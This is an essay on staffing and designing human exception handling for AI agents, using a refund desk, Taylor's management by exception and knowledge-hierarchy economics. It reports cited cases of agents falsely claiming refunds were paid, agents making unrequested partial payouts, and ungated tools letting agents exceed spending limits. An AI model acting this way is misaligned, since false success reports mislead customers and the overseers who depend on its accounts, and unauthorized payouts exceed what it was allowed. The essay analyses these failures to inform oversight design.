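# Humans as exception handlers at the top of hierarchies of AI agents

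## What it means for a person to handle exceptions from AI agents

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a multi-step task using tools such as databases and payment systems, without a person directing each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, place purchase orders and write code. In some of these settings, agents finish most of the work and pass the remaining cases to a few people. An exception is a case that the agent cannot settle, or is not allowed to settle, without a person, and an exception handler is the person who receives and decides it. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes agents making most routine decisions while people step in for exceptions, high-risk situations and cases that need contextual judgment. The work is divided this way because human attention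 is scarce. Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that one person may be able to supervise a single agent in detail but not hundreds, so somebody has to choose which decisions deserve a person's time.

### One request at a refund desk

An imaginary refund desk at an online shop receives 10,000 requests a day. Agents finish 95% of them and people handle the other 500, which take six minutes each, or 50 hours of human work a day. The 5% of requests that go to people is the desk's escalation rate, and the six minutes is its handling time.

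One of the 10,000 requests comes from a customer who wants a refund for a $1,200 coffee machine that arrived with a cracked boiler. The agent first has to establish who she is. It can do this like the retail agent in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test suite in which agents serve simulated customers. That agent's written policy requires it to find the customer's account by email, or by name and zip code, before it does anything else. The refund agent then finds the order, looks at her photograph of the boiler and compares the claim with the returns policy. The claim is valid, so the shop owes her a refund, but it allows its agents to pay out at most $500 on their own. The agent therefore pays nothing, tells the customer that a colleague will take over, and escalates the case, which means transferring it to a person.

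A good escalation includes the work the agent has already done, so that the person doesn't have to start over. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a similar case in purchasing. An agent with a $10,000 limit is about to submit a $45,000 order. The system suspends the order, sends a structured message to the supply chain manager and records the escalation in an audit trail. The order goes out only after the manager approves it. At the refund desk, the person reads what the agent checked and why it stopped, and looks at the photograph. She can pay in full, offer a replacement, refuse, or ask the customer for more information. The desk then records the agent's reason for stopping, the decision, who made it and when. It should also record her reasons, because without them nobody can later tell whether she considered the case or approved it by reflex.

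Refusals and unrequested compromises can look like escalations, but they are not. If a customer asks for a refund three years after the purchase, the agent can refuse. Under the *τ²-Bench* policy, the agent denies requests that break the rules and transfers a customer only when the request falls outside what the agent can do. Such refusals belong to the 9,500 finished cases. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of an unrequested compromise, much like the coffee machine case. A customer requests $1,200 from a support agent with a $500 limit. An agent that pays her $500 on its own initiative fails the test because she never accepted the smaller sum.

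### Silent errors and audits

"Finished" means only that the agent closed the case. Some of the 9,500 results will be wrong, and a wrong result that the agent doesn't escalate is a silent error. The agent may pay the wrong amount, refuse a refund to a customer who was entitled to one, or report a payment that never happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to her card when the database has no record of it.

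That study examined 9,876 runs of customer-service tasks on *τ²-Bench*, with models from eight families. False reports of success made up 44–52% of all failures in the domains where only the agent could act on the system, but 3% in the domain where the simulated customer could also check the system's state. So when an agent fails, it often doesn't alert anyone, and a desk that relies on escalation alone will miss those cases. These are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often a refund agent fails. The 3% figure suggests that it may help to have someone who can check the actual state of the system, though the domains differ in other ways too. A refund customer is somewhere in between, since she can check her bank balance, but perhaps a week later.

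If 2% of the desk's finished cases are wrong, 190 errors a day never reach an exception handler. To find them, the shop needs an audit, in which a person checks a sample of the cases that agents finished on their own. If she draws 200 finished cases at random each day and compares them with the order and payment records, she should find about four errors. One day's sample is too small to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 3% with any confidence, but a month of samples is enough.

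Software could do part of the auditing, but it can miss many failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) tracked silent failures in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs behind 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks. People looking at the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, and the automated checks showed no problem during most of the incidents. The 70% may not carry over to other systems, because this is a single system that its builder may have understood unusually well. The mechanism probably does carry over, because the failures produced plausible text, which passes any check that wasn't designed with that failure in mind.

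### Not knowing and not being allowed

The agent with the coffee machine had the right answer but lacked permission to act on it, which is an authority exception. Another customer writes that her parcel contained somebody else's order, and the warehouse records contradict each other. The agent has permission to pay, since the order cost $40, but it cannot work out what happened, which is a knowledge exception. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists two triggers for bringing in a person that match these exceptions fairly well: repeated failure, such as still not understanding the customer after several attempts, and high-risk actions, such as a large refund or a cancelled order.

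Better models affect the two kinds of exception differently. A more capable agent will resolve more of the contradictory warehouse records, so there will be fewer knowledge exceptions. But it will still have a $500 limit until a person changes it. Foster writes that an agent's ability to spend money does not give it the authority to do so for every goal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) likewise treats autonomy as something designers choose separately from what the agent can do, so a very capable agent may still have to consult a person before every step.

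Human organizations already work this way. In an example from *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), a country manager at a consumer-goods company may approve discounts of up to 10%. Larger discounts need a regional director's approval, and those above 25% also need the finance department's. The limit doesn't mean that the country manager is incapable of judging a 12% discount.

Some authority limits exist because people doubt the agent's knowledge, and these should loosen as the doubts fade. OpenAI recommends human oversight of high-risk actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", which implies that most limits are of this kind. If the shop set its $500 limit because early agents made mistakes with large refunds, it should raise the limit once the mistakes stop. But when a customer threatens to sue, the shop may want a named employee to be responsible for the reply,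 even if the agent could have drafted it just as well. If half of the 500 daily escalations are knowledge exceptions and half are authority exceptions, a new model that halves the knowledge exceptions leaves 375 cases, and even a model that never lacks an answer leaves 250 until a manager changes a limit.

Authority exceptions are also easier to detect, at least when the limit is a number. Comparing $1,200 with $500 takes no judgment, so ordinary software outside the model can do it. In the test reported in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, one group of agents had direct access to a refund tool with no built-in limit, and a refund went through in 54 of 60 runs. Where the platform enforced the $500 limit, no refund above it went through. Knowledge exceptions have no equivalent safeguard, because something must first detect that the agent's answer is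 unreliable, and when nothing does, the result is a silent error. The legal threat has the same problem, because although the shop escalates it for reasons of authority, the agent first has to recognize it in an angry paragraph.

Economists had a theory of knowledge exceptions before AI agents existed. In a knowledge hierarchy, less knowledgeable workers try each problem first and pass the ones they cannot solve to more knowledgeable colleagues. IESE Insight's *How to understand AI’s potential impact on knowledge jobs* gives the example of a law firm, where several associates work under each partner and take the fairly routine problems, which frees the partner's scarce time for the most important cases. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) notes that senior experts in such firms work mainly as exception handlers and do little of the frontline work.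 The refund desk has the same structure, with AI agents in place of the associates, and the number of people it needs depends on the escalation rate and the handling time. The theory explains why the warehouse puzzle goes to a more experienced person, but it is much less useful for explaining why the coffee machine case does.

### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

Discussions of human oversight usually sort people by their position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) gives the common version, in which a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and intervenes when needed, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Exception handling differs from all three, as the refund desk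 shows.

| Arrangement | What the person does at the refund desk | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each of the 10,000 decisions | No decision takes effect |
| On the loop | Watches decisions as they happen and stops bad ones | All 10,000 take effect |
| Over the loop | Sets the refund policy and reviews weekly totals | All 10,000 take effect under the old policy |
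| Exception handling | Decides the 500 escalated cases | 9,500 take effect and 500 wait |

Approving all 10,000 decisions would take about 167 hours a day even at one minute each, compared with 50 hours for the exceptions. Watching a live stream takes less time, but the person has to notice a bad refund herself among thousands of good ones. An exception handler doesn't have to spot problems herself, because the agent or a rule selects cases for her, and they wait until she gets to them. But if the agent or the rule misses a bad refund, she never learns about it.

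Writers apply the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" to exception handling in incompatible ways. Darapaneni and colleagues include intervening on exceptions in "on the loop", while *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* uses "in the loop" for nearly the same thing, a system that the AI drives with selective human intervention. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose replacing the spatial distinction with a causal one, based on whether the process can produce its output without the person. If it can't, the person is a gate, and in the loop. If the process runs by default and the person can only prevent or change the result, the person is a switch, and on the loop. For example, a rule that a refund needs approval creates a gate, while a rule that a refund goes out in ten minutes unless somebody vetoes it creates a switch.

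By this test, the answer depends on the decision. For the coffee machine, the exception handler is a gate. For the 9,500 finished cases she is neither, unless someone is watching them live. The auditor who checks yesterday's refunds has what Baum and Laux call asynchronous involvement, which corrects the system's future behavior but comes too late for the decision being checked. (The shop can still send a customer the money it owes her, but that is a new decision.) The manager who set the $500 limit exercised anticipatory control by restricting, before any request arrived, what the agents could do. In a small shop, one person may fill all these roles.

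Of the five roles that Feng and colleagues say a user can have toward an agent, the "approver" is closest to the exception handler. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot get past or needs approval for a consequential action. The next role on their scale, the "observer", can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

### A coding agent that asks before every command

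Coding agents are a useful test case because they seem at first to escalate constantly. For example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent proposes to run the tests, install a library, and then delete a temporary folder, and it waits for the developer's approval before each command.

A developer who must approve every command is in the loop, but she is not handling exceptions. The agent can run the tests and nobody objects to its doing so, so she can't tell from a request for permission whether this command differs from the last one. The agent escalates 100% of its commands. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the usual consequence as "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving and stop paying close attention. Darapaneni and colleagues go further and call approval of each action impossible by construction for an agent that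 works through a long task. That is a little too strong, since an agent can wait for approval as many times as its designers like, but a person can't keep giving each request real thought as the number grows.

The developer can also change the same tool's settings to list the commands that the agent may run freely and require approval for the rest. A request to delete files outside the project folder is then an authority exception. If the agent has tried three repairs and the tests still fail, it can stop and return control to her, which is a knowledge exception. OpenAI's guide describes escalation for a coding agent this way. If she allows every command and watches the screen, ready to stop the agent, she is on the loop. If she reviews only the finished change before adding it to the product, she is a gate for the change as a whole but has no part in the individual commands.

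In every setting, the developer has a personal stake in the outcome because the agent is working for her, whereas the refund desk employee who decides about the coffee machine has none in whether the customer gets her $1,200. Every request for approval delays the repair the developer wants. Mitchell and colleagues stress that the user has two roles at once, trying to reach her own goal with the agent while also judging whether each of its steps is safe.

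## The exception principle in management, from Taylor onward

Factories and offices left exceptions to managers long before anyone could delegate to software. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor named the practice the exception principle in *Shop Management* (1903). He didn't claim to have invented it, and Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), a study of air traffic control, trace the idea back to at least 1886. Taylor thought managers were using it increasingly, but only in isolated cases and mostly without seeing that it could apply everywhere.

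### What Taylor wanted the manager to see

Taylor criticized the manager who thinks he must initial every letter and report because seeing them all makes him feel in touch with the business. Under the exception principle, the manager receives only summaries, which cover every part of the business and always compare results with earlier ones. An assistant first goes through them and marks whatever departs from past averages or from the standards. The manager can then see in a few minutes whether things are getting better or worse, which leaves him time to consider broad policy and study "the character and fitness of the important men under him".

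The assistant has to mark unusually good results as well as bad ones. Taylor doesn't argue for this in the passage, but it fits his wider system, which rewarded and promoted people who did well. A good result can also be a sign of a problem. If the agents at the refund desk start settling claims for one product in half the usual time, they may have found a better procedure, or they may have stopped looking at the photographs, and a manager who receives only reports of trouble would not find out about either.

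*Shop Management* also describes a case, rather than a summary, going up the hierarchy. Taylor replaced the all-purpose foreman with several specialists, so a "gang boss" and a "speed boss" took charge of the same workman one after the other, and they often clashed. Disputes they couldn't settle went to the foremen above them, and then to the assistant superintendent if those two disagreed. His rulings built up what Taylor called the "unwritten code of laws" of the shop. This process is much closer to escalation at the refund desk than the marked-up report is. It also suggests that an exception handler should produce precedents as well as decisions, so that somebody changes the agent's instructions if she has approved forty refunds for cracks in the same model of boiler.

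The exception principle saved the manager's time without reducing staff. Taylor wanted a planning department so complete that, in theory, the works could run for a month without the manager. He compared three large, successful companies in the same line of business and found one "non-producer" (such as an officer, clerk, foreman or draftsman) for every six or seven people who worked with their hands. A notoriously bad competitor had one for about eleven. Four companies are weak evidence, and Taylor was arguing for his own system. Still, he clearly thought a few people at the top could manage by exception only if many others specified, inspected and recorded the work.

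### From General Motors to the control room

Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924 that routine details never reached him and that "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, quote the remark to illustrate knowledge hierarchies, a subject that Garicano (2000) introduced to economics in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*. The remark doesn't show whether cases reached Sloan because his subordinates lacked the knowledge to settle them or the authority, though at the top of a car company it was probably often authority.

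Accountants turned the principle into a monthly routine called variance reporting. A variance is the gap between the actual cost and the expected cost, which the company sets in advance. If a factory expects to spend $10,000 on steel and spends $11,500, the report shows an unfavorable variance of 15%. A manager who looks only at variances above 10% will investigate the steel and ignore a 4% overrun on paint. But if the buyer saves $1,500 by choosing cheap steel and the workshop then wastes $1,500 more of it, the total variance is zero and hides the waste. A report that separates price from quantity shows both variances, and the favorable price variance explains the waste.

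Lester Bittel published *Management by Exception* in 1964. According to Dekker and Woods, Bittel valued the method because it simplified and systematized the manager's job, and earlier writers had recommended it as a counterweight to managers preoccupied with control. It gained a reputation for success in areas as different as quality control, employee morale and financial ratios. In the mid-1970s, engineers who studied how people supervise automated machinery adopted it, with a computer doing the work of Taylor's assistant. One of them, Wiener, summarized the rule in 1988 as leaving managers alone while things are going to plan and not burdening them with reports of normal conditions.

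Dekker and Woods think the essential features survived this transfer. But Taylor's manager received a condensed report on everything, while Wiener's manager receives nothing until somebody or something raises a flag. The refund desk's queue follows Wiener's rule. A person who sees only the escalated cases has no ordinary ones to compare them with.

### Active and passive managers

Leadership researchers later divided management by exception into active and passive forms. Active managers watch for mistakes and departures from standards and step in early, while passive ones wait until problems reach them. A meta-analysis of 626 correlations from 87 sources found that neither form was consistently related to outcomes such as followers' satisfaction and leaders' effectiveness. Transformational leadership, in which the leader inspires followers and attends to their development, had an overall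 correlation of 0.44 with the outcomes. The correlation was 0.39 for rewarding people for agreed results and −0.37 for laissez-faire leadership, in which the leader avoids the job.

That is weak support for a practice with such a good reputation. It may also favor Taylor's insistence that managers attend to good exceptions as well as bad ones, since rewarding good results did much better than responding to bad ones. But these are correlations from studies of human leaders and followers, and some of the outcomes are how the followers felt, so we can learn little from them about a refund agent.

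The distinction between active and passive management by exception does carry over to supervising AI agents. A person who only handles escalated cases is managing passively, and she becomes partly active when she also audits finished cases. Dekker and Woods favor the active version. They argue that the textbook picture of a supervisor who waits for reports is wrong, because research has found that effective supervisors go looking for information. They borrow the image of a "directed telescope", which the supervisor can point at any part of the operation.

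Both kinds of manager depend on four assumptions: someone can specify the normal cases beforehand, deviations are visible, someone below reports them faithfully, and the manager still understands the work.

### Knowing beforehand what is normal

An exception is a departure from a standard. Taylor called complete standardization of tools and methods "absolutely indispensable", and he preferred uniformly second-class tools to a mixture of first, second and third class. A machine shop could come close to complete standardization because it repeated the same operations for years.

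The usual objection to the exception principle is that nobody can list in advance the cases that matter most. In the 1990s, aviation planners wanted aircraft to choose their own routes, with controllers stepping in only in exceptional situations. Dekker and Woods examined the proposed triggers for stepping in, which included separation in miles, a complicated measure of traffic density, and other conditions that compromise safety. The measurable triggers can miss trouble that builds up in some other way. The last trigger covers everything, but controllers must still decide which conditions compromise safety, and the list was supposed to replace that judgment.

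This premise is mostly weaker with AI agents. Conventional software stops when it meets a case its designers didn't foresee, which is a kind of escalation. An agent built on a language model will usually attempt the case. That is why companies want agents for varied work, but it also means a strange request can go through as an ordinary one. Speed makes the problem worse. The refund desk's $500 limit applies to each payment separately, so agents could quickly pay a thousand fraudulent claims of $40 each, or $40,000, without ever reaching it. The shop would also need a limit on totals, or something like Taylor's comparative report. But where the shop can express a limit as a number, the premise is stronger than it was in Taylor's day, because software can enforce the limit every time and a foreman could not.

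### Seeing the deviations

Taylor brought in the inspectors first. He wanted the whole inspection system running smoothly before anyone pushed the men to produce more, because otherwise quality would probably fall as quantity rose. His inspectors had the advantage of checking metal parts, which they could measure.

Automated plants took some of that advantage away. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on the steelmaker Hoogovens, where supervisors of newly automated processes could see little of what the system was doing, and its complexity hid the sources of malfunctions. In their own study, they gave working controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of the proposed air traffic system and had them resolve invented incidents together, such as a communications failure or a loss of cabin pressure. Controllers who intervened early had trouble justifying the intervention and carrying it out,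 while those who waited had to take over a situation that might already be getting worse. Having a computer flag the exceptions didn't solve this, because it typically flagged them too early or too late. Since the system was only a proposal, the study can't show how often this would happen in practice, but the participants were experienced and the incidents were realistic.

Part of the difficulty is that a threshold measures the wrong thing. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, which is a disturbance in the process, from an exception, which is a judgment that somebody is handling the disturbance badly or soon will be. Two aircraft on converging courses are an anomaly, but if both crews are already turning away, the controller has no reason to intervene. At the refund desk, software can detect an angry customer fairly easily, but the supervisor needs to know whether the agent is dealing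 with her properly.

A company can log every lookup and payment an AI agent makes, which no foreman could do for a man at a lathe, but errors are harder to see because silent ones don't stand out in what the agent writes. So the premise holds better than it used to when the company checks the agent's work against independent records, and worse when it relies on reading the agent's output. The controllers' bind is also milder at a refund desk, since a suspended refund can wait an hour without much harm, but it returns when a person has to interrupt an agent halfway through a long task.

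### Getting faithful reports from below

Taylor describes workmen who dawdled over jobs to avoid setting a record, and a machinist whose workmates ordered him to slow to half speed or be thrown over the fence. He didn't rely on goodwill for accurate reports, and for routine information he tied the report to the worker's pay. Each man wrote his time and the details the planning room needed on one card, and the office didn't enter his pay until the card was complete and correct. Taylor wanted the same rule for inspectors, gang bosses and clerks.

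A card like this can secure facts that somebody can check. It is much less help with bad news that the form doesn't ask about, and the objection to filtered reports is strongest there. Everyone who condenses a report decides what to leave out, and may prefer to leave out his own mistakes. The manager at the top sees only the summary and can't tell what is missing. Taylor saw part of this problem. He wrote that an employer who walks through his works in kid gloves and talks down to his men has no chance of learning what they really think. Sloan also seems to have distrusted easy agreement. Simmons, in *The Sloan legacy*, tells how he once found all his executives in favor of a decision and postponed the matter to the next meeting to give them time to develop some disagreement.

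An AI agent has no wages to protect and no workmates to threaten it, so the motives that worried Taylor mostly don't apply. Neither does his remedy of withholding pay. But an agent can still report falsely without a worker's motives, as the airline agent did with its imaginary refund. The economic models leave out this problem. In Ide and Talamàs' model, people who cannot solve a problem can seek help, which assumes they know they haven't solved it.

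The premise is therefore weaker if the exception handler depends on the agent's own account. The shop can partly fix this with a software version of the pay card that keeps a case open until the payment record matches what the agent told the customer. This would catch a refund that was promised but never paid, though not one paid to the wrong person. Having another AI agent do the job of Taylor's assistant, reading the results and marking the exceptions, would help less if both agents run on the same model, because they may well overlook the same things.

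### Understanding the work from above

Taylor had been an apprentice, laborer, machinist and gang boss before he became a manager. As master mechanic at Midvale Steel, he asked an assistant to write instructions for overhauling the boilers. When the assistant failed, Taylor cleaned and overhauled a set himself, timed each step, and wrote the instructions. By his figures, they cut the cost of the job from $62 to $11. At Bethlehem Steel he ran the lathe himself to train the first speed bosses, which took three weeks to two months per man. A manager with this background can read a marked-up summary in a few minutes because he knows what the numbers stand for.

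The objection is that the exception principle uses up this knowledge and does nothing to replace it. The next manager may never have done the routine work, and the principle keeps him away from it. The result can be like that at Hoogovens, where supervisors didn't know how their own corrections would interact with the automatic ones, so they often did nothing while a problem grew.

AI agents most weaken the exception principle's premise that a manager can consult people who know the work. Several layers of men between Taylor's manager and the lathe knew how to run it, and he could send for one of them. If agents do all the routine work, the exception handler may be the only person left who can judge it, and her own skill may fade for lack of practice.

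Judging subordinates does get easier when they are AI agents. Taylor wanted the manager to study the character of his important men, but complained that nobody could tell in advance which candidates would make good foremen. About two in three left or proved unsatisfactory. A company can test an AI model before giving it any work, and the results apply, at least roughly, to every copy. But when the supplier replaces the model, the company has to test again.

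## How many people a hierarchy of agents needs in theory

Garicano's model of knowledge hierarchies contains a formula for how many workers one expert can support. The model starts from a shortage of expert time. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) point out in *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies* that an expert can reuse her knowledge, but only during the hours she works. A firm could train everybody to her level, but most would rarely use what they learned, so a knowledge hierarchy is cheaper.

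The workers have to try every problem first, because nobody knows how hard a problem is until someone tries it. If a clerk could sort the problems by difficulty on arrival, the hard ones could go straight to the experts.

### The span of one expert

In the two-layer version that Ide and Talamàs use, a problem's difficulty is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A person with knowledge *z* can solve every problem up to difficulty *z*, so *z* is also the share of problems she can solve. Each worker attempts one problem per unit of time, say an hour. She asks an expert, called a solver, about the share she cannot solve, 1 − *z*. Each question takes a fraction *h* of the solver's hour.

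A solver with *n* workers gets *n*(1 − *z*) questions an hour and spends *h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) hours answering them. Her time is full when this equals one hour:

*h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1, so *n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

Suppose workers each take on one problem an hour and solve 95% of them, and the solver takes six minutes to answer each question they send her. Then 200 workers send her ten questions an hour, which fill her time, so her span is 200. If the workers solve 99%, her span is 1,000.

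In a firm with a fixed number of problems, each percentage-point rise in the share that workers solve themselves saves the same amount of expert time. But going from 95% to 96% adds 50 workers to an expert's span, while going from 98% to 99% adds 500, so spans can exaggerate progress.

The solver's own knowledge doesn't appear in the formula, because a question takes her the same time whether or not she can answer it. But it does affect what the team produces. If she can solve 99% of all problems, she will settle about eight of the ten questions and spend twelve minutes on the other two without solving them. That is still a good use of her hour, since she would have solved at most one problem by working alone.

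### Counting cases instead of agents

The formula counts workers, which makes little sense when the workers are AI agents. Suppose the refund desk's agents take ten minutes per request and escalate 5% of them, and a person takes six minutes per exception. The formula then gives a span of 33 agents. If faster agents take one minute per request, the span drops to three or four. The person does the same amount of work in both cases, because either group of agents handles about 200 requests an hour.

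The shop can also start more agents whenever it likes. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is abundant relative to human time, partly because current AI models work an estimated 10 to 100 times faster than people. Human time is then the only limit, and it is simpler to leave the agents out:

human hours = cases × escalation rate × handling time

The refund desk needs about eight people to handle its 50 hours of exceptions a day if each has six productive hours. If the agents finish 99% of requests, the remaining 100 cases take ten hours, which is work for about two people. These figures are averages, and a real desk would need more people to cope with its busy hours. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) explicitly leaves out queues and idle time.

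Better agents reduce human work only if the escalation rate falls faster than volume grows. If volume grows tenfold, to 100,000 requests a day, agents that handle 99% of them still escalate 1,000, which take 100 hours of work and about 17 people. That is twice as many people as the desk needed at 95% and the original volume, even though the agents escalate a fifth as often.

A refund desk probably won't see tenfold growth, since customers can only return what they have bought. Such growth is more likely in work that companies skip today because it costs too much, such as reading every supplier contract in full. The main model in Ide and Talamàs' first paper likewise describes an economy where there are always more problems worth attempting than people and agents can get to.

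The escalation rate is also not quite the same as the 1 − *z* in the formula. In Garicano's model, workers ask about exactly the problems they can't solve, whereas agents also escalate authority exceptions and fail to escalate silent errors. If half of the desk's exceptions are authority exceptions, handling those alone takes about four people, and the desk cannot reach 99% unless a manager raises some limits.

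Silent errors have the opposite effect, making the number of people needed look too low. If the agents also escalated the desk's 190 silent errors a day, the desk would need three more people. A desk whose agents overlook their own mistakes therefore looks cheaper to run than one whose agents notice them.

### The cost of checking

Audits add to the hours. If the agents finish 99% of requests and the shop audits 2% of those, somebody checks 198 cases a day. At three minutes each, this takes about ten hours, as long as handling all the exceptions. An audit takes less time than an exception because the auditor only has to compare the result with the records, but there are more audits.

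Unlike exceptions, audits don't have to grow with volume. A random sample of 200 cases measures the error rate about as well in 100,000 requests as in 10,000. But at ten times the volume, the same sample still finds only about four errors a day, while ten times as many customers get a wrong result. The sample may also have to grow if the agents improve, because errors become harder to find. When only 0.2% of finished cases are wrong, an auditor has to check about 2,000 cases to find four errors, which takes 100 hours. A shop can check far fewer if it only wants to know that errors are rare, and not what kinds remain.

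The alternative, one-minute approval of every request, takes about 28 people.

| Arrangement | Requests a day | Human hours a day | People, at six hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions only, agents finish 95% | 10,000 | 50 | 8.3 |
| Exceptions only, agents finish 99% | 10,000 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Exceptions at 99%, plus a 2% audit | 10,000 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Exceptions only, agents finish 99% | 100,000 | 100 | 16.7 |
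| One-minute approval of every request | 10,000 | 167 | 27.8 |

Unlike exception handlers, the 28 people have a chance to stop silent errors before they reach a customer. If 2% of the agents' decisions are wrong and the approvers catch every error, they spend 50 minutes of work on each one. That is well worth the time if the errors are wrongly refused insurance claims, but not if they are $40 refunds. The 50-minute figure also assumes that approvers can notice an error in one minute.

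Approval also has the drawback that the human time it requires hardly falls as agents improve. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* models a firm whose workers validate everything the AI produces, because a single error can cost far more than the task is worth. In one of its illustrations, checking a task takes 40% as long as doing it by hand, and redoing it after an error takes 80%. If the AI gets a tenth of its tasks wrong, workers spend an average of 48% of the original time on each automated task. If it makes no errors, they still spend 40%. These percentages are assumptions, but any firm that checks everything will have some minimum checking time. With exception handling, human hours can fall almost to zero if the agents are reliable enough.

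That model also has a layer of experts above the workers, and the number of workers per expert first falls and then rises as the AI takes on more tasks. With the same illustrative values and a 10% error rate, there are 3.4 workers per expert without AI, about 3.3 when the AI does 40% of tasks, and 5.8 when it does 80%. The ratio falls at first because the firm needs fewer of both, but the number of workers drops slightly faster. It rises later because workers have to know at least as much as the AI to check it, and workers who know that much rarely need to ask an expert.

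### When only the hardest cases remain

These calculations assume that the average handling time stays at six minutes, and Garicano's formula also treats *h* as a constant. But if better agents take over the easier exceptions, the ones that still reach a person will take longer on average. Suppose that 400 of the desk's 500 exceptions take four minutes and the other 100 take fourteen, for an average of six. If the agents learn to settle the 400 easy ones, the remaining 100 take 23 hours in total, so the desk needs about four people, not the two that the simple calculation gives. The desk still gets most of the expected reduction in staff, but a forecast that ignored the longer handling time would leave it with half the people it needs.

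The person will also fail to answer a larger share of the questions. The solver who can solve 99% of all problems can answer 80% of her workers' questions when they solve 95% of problems themselves, half when they solve 98%, and none when they solve 99%. The formula gives her a span of 1,000 at that point, even though her workers no longer have any reason to ask her.

A good handover from the agent, among other things, shortens handling time. Halving handling time from six minutes to three saves the desk 25 hours a day, as much as halving the escalation rate, and may be easier. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg think that improvements in communication since the late 1980s shortened handling time for human experts, who could then deal with more tasks and earned much more as a result.

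A person can also do only so much difficult work in a day. Six productive hours may be realistic when most exceptions are simple approvals, but too many when every case is difficult. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says researchers still have to establish how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors, and notes that a manager's span is known to depend on the goal and the field. The formula is best read as an upper limit on the span, because it assumes that the solver works equally well throughout the hour.

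### Who is left at the top

Garicano's hierarchy puts the most knowledgeable people at the top, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone at the refund desk knows more than the agents. Ide and Talamàs' first paper examines which people become workers and which become solvers once autonomous AI is available. If the AI is "basic", meaning it knows about as much as people who were workers before, some of those people become solvers, and the most knowledgeable people support AI workers. If it is "advanced", meaning it knows as much as people who were solvers, it answers questions from the least knowledgeable workers, and the weakest human solvers move down into routine work. In both cases, human solvers know at least as much as the AI, and human workers know no more than it does. The result assumes that everybody's knowledge fits on a single scale, so it shows who would be at the top if firms could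 rank people and agents perfectly and hired accordingly.

A person who knows only slightly more than the agents produces more by working alone than by supporting them. In one of the paper's illustrations, the AI can solve 85% of problems and each question takes half a unit of the solver's time. By the formula, one solver can then support about 13 agents. But those agents could solve 85% of their problems without her, so she contributes only the additional problems she can solve. She needs to be able to solve about 92% of problems before supporting agents produces more than working alone.

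The number of such people the economy needs depends on how much work there is. In *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, Garicano (2025) separates two situations. When there are more opportunities than computing power to pursue them, even very strong AI is still paired with people, because human time remains the scarce input. When computing power is so plentiful that it is practically free, autonomous AI drives out everyone who knows less than it does, and if it knows more than almost everyone, people contribute nothing. Ide and Talamàs reach a similar conclusion for the second situation, but in their model the most knowledgeable people still handle what the AI cannot solve. The refund desk is closer to the second situation, since extra computing power doesn't create more refund requests.

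*The Turing Valley* drops the single scale and allows people and AI each to know things that the other doesn't. In one example, the AI can solve 40 of 100 problems and a person can solve 30, with an overlap of only ten. The AI tries all 100 first and passes the 60 it can't solve to the person, who solves 20 of them. That is one in three, slightly better than the 30 in 100 she would solve if the problems were picked at random. She is therefore worth having at the top even though the AI solves more problems overall. This picture seems to me more realistic than a single scale, because current AI systems are much better than people at some things and much worse at others. Whether she could also judge the AI's answers to the 40 problems it claims to have solved is a separate question.

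The example also shows why it matters that the AI goes first. If the person worked on all 100 problems alongside it, she would still add only 20 solutions, but she would spend her time on 100 problems instead of 60. Ide and Talamàs prove that in their model, having both attempt every problem is always worse than letting the AI try first and refer its failures. But the proof again assumes that the AI knows when it has failed, so it has little bearing on having a person approve every case to catch silent errors.

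In this version, referrals don't have to get harder as the AI improves. Of the 60 cases that reach the person, 40 are beyond her too, and she spends two thirds of her time on them. Suppose a new model learns to solve 20 of those 40. The AI then refers 40 cases, and she solves half of them. Her workload falls by a third and her success rate rises, but she still solves the same 20 cases. If the new model instead learned to solve those 20, she would also have 40 cases left, but she would solve none of them. A manager could tell which improvement had happened from the share of escalated cases that people settle, but not from the escalation rate, which is the same after both.

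She might also solve some of the 40 difficult cases by combining her knowledge with the agent's. At the refund desk, an agent might be able to read the boiler manufacturer's technical fault report but have no way to question the warehouse staff, whom she can phone. She can't follow the report herself, but if the agent explains it when escalating the case, she may be able to settle a case that neither could have settled alone. This wouldn't reduce the number of escalations, but more of them would end with an answer for the customer.

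## Waiting times, surges and the people behind robotaxis

A desk staffed only for the average amount of work will fall behind. Suppose the refund desk is open ten hours a day and its 500 exceptions arrive at about 50 an hour. At six minutes each, they keep five people busy on average. But some hours bring 60 cases and others 40. Five people fall behind in the busy hours and can't work ahead in the quiet ones, because they can't decide a case before it arrives.

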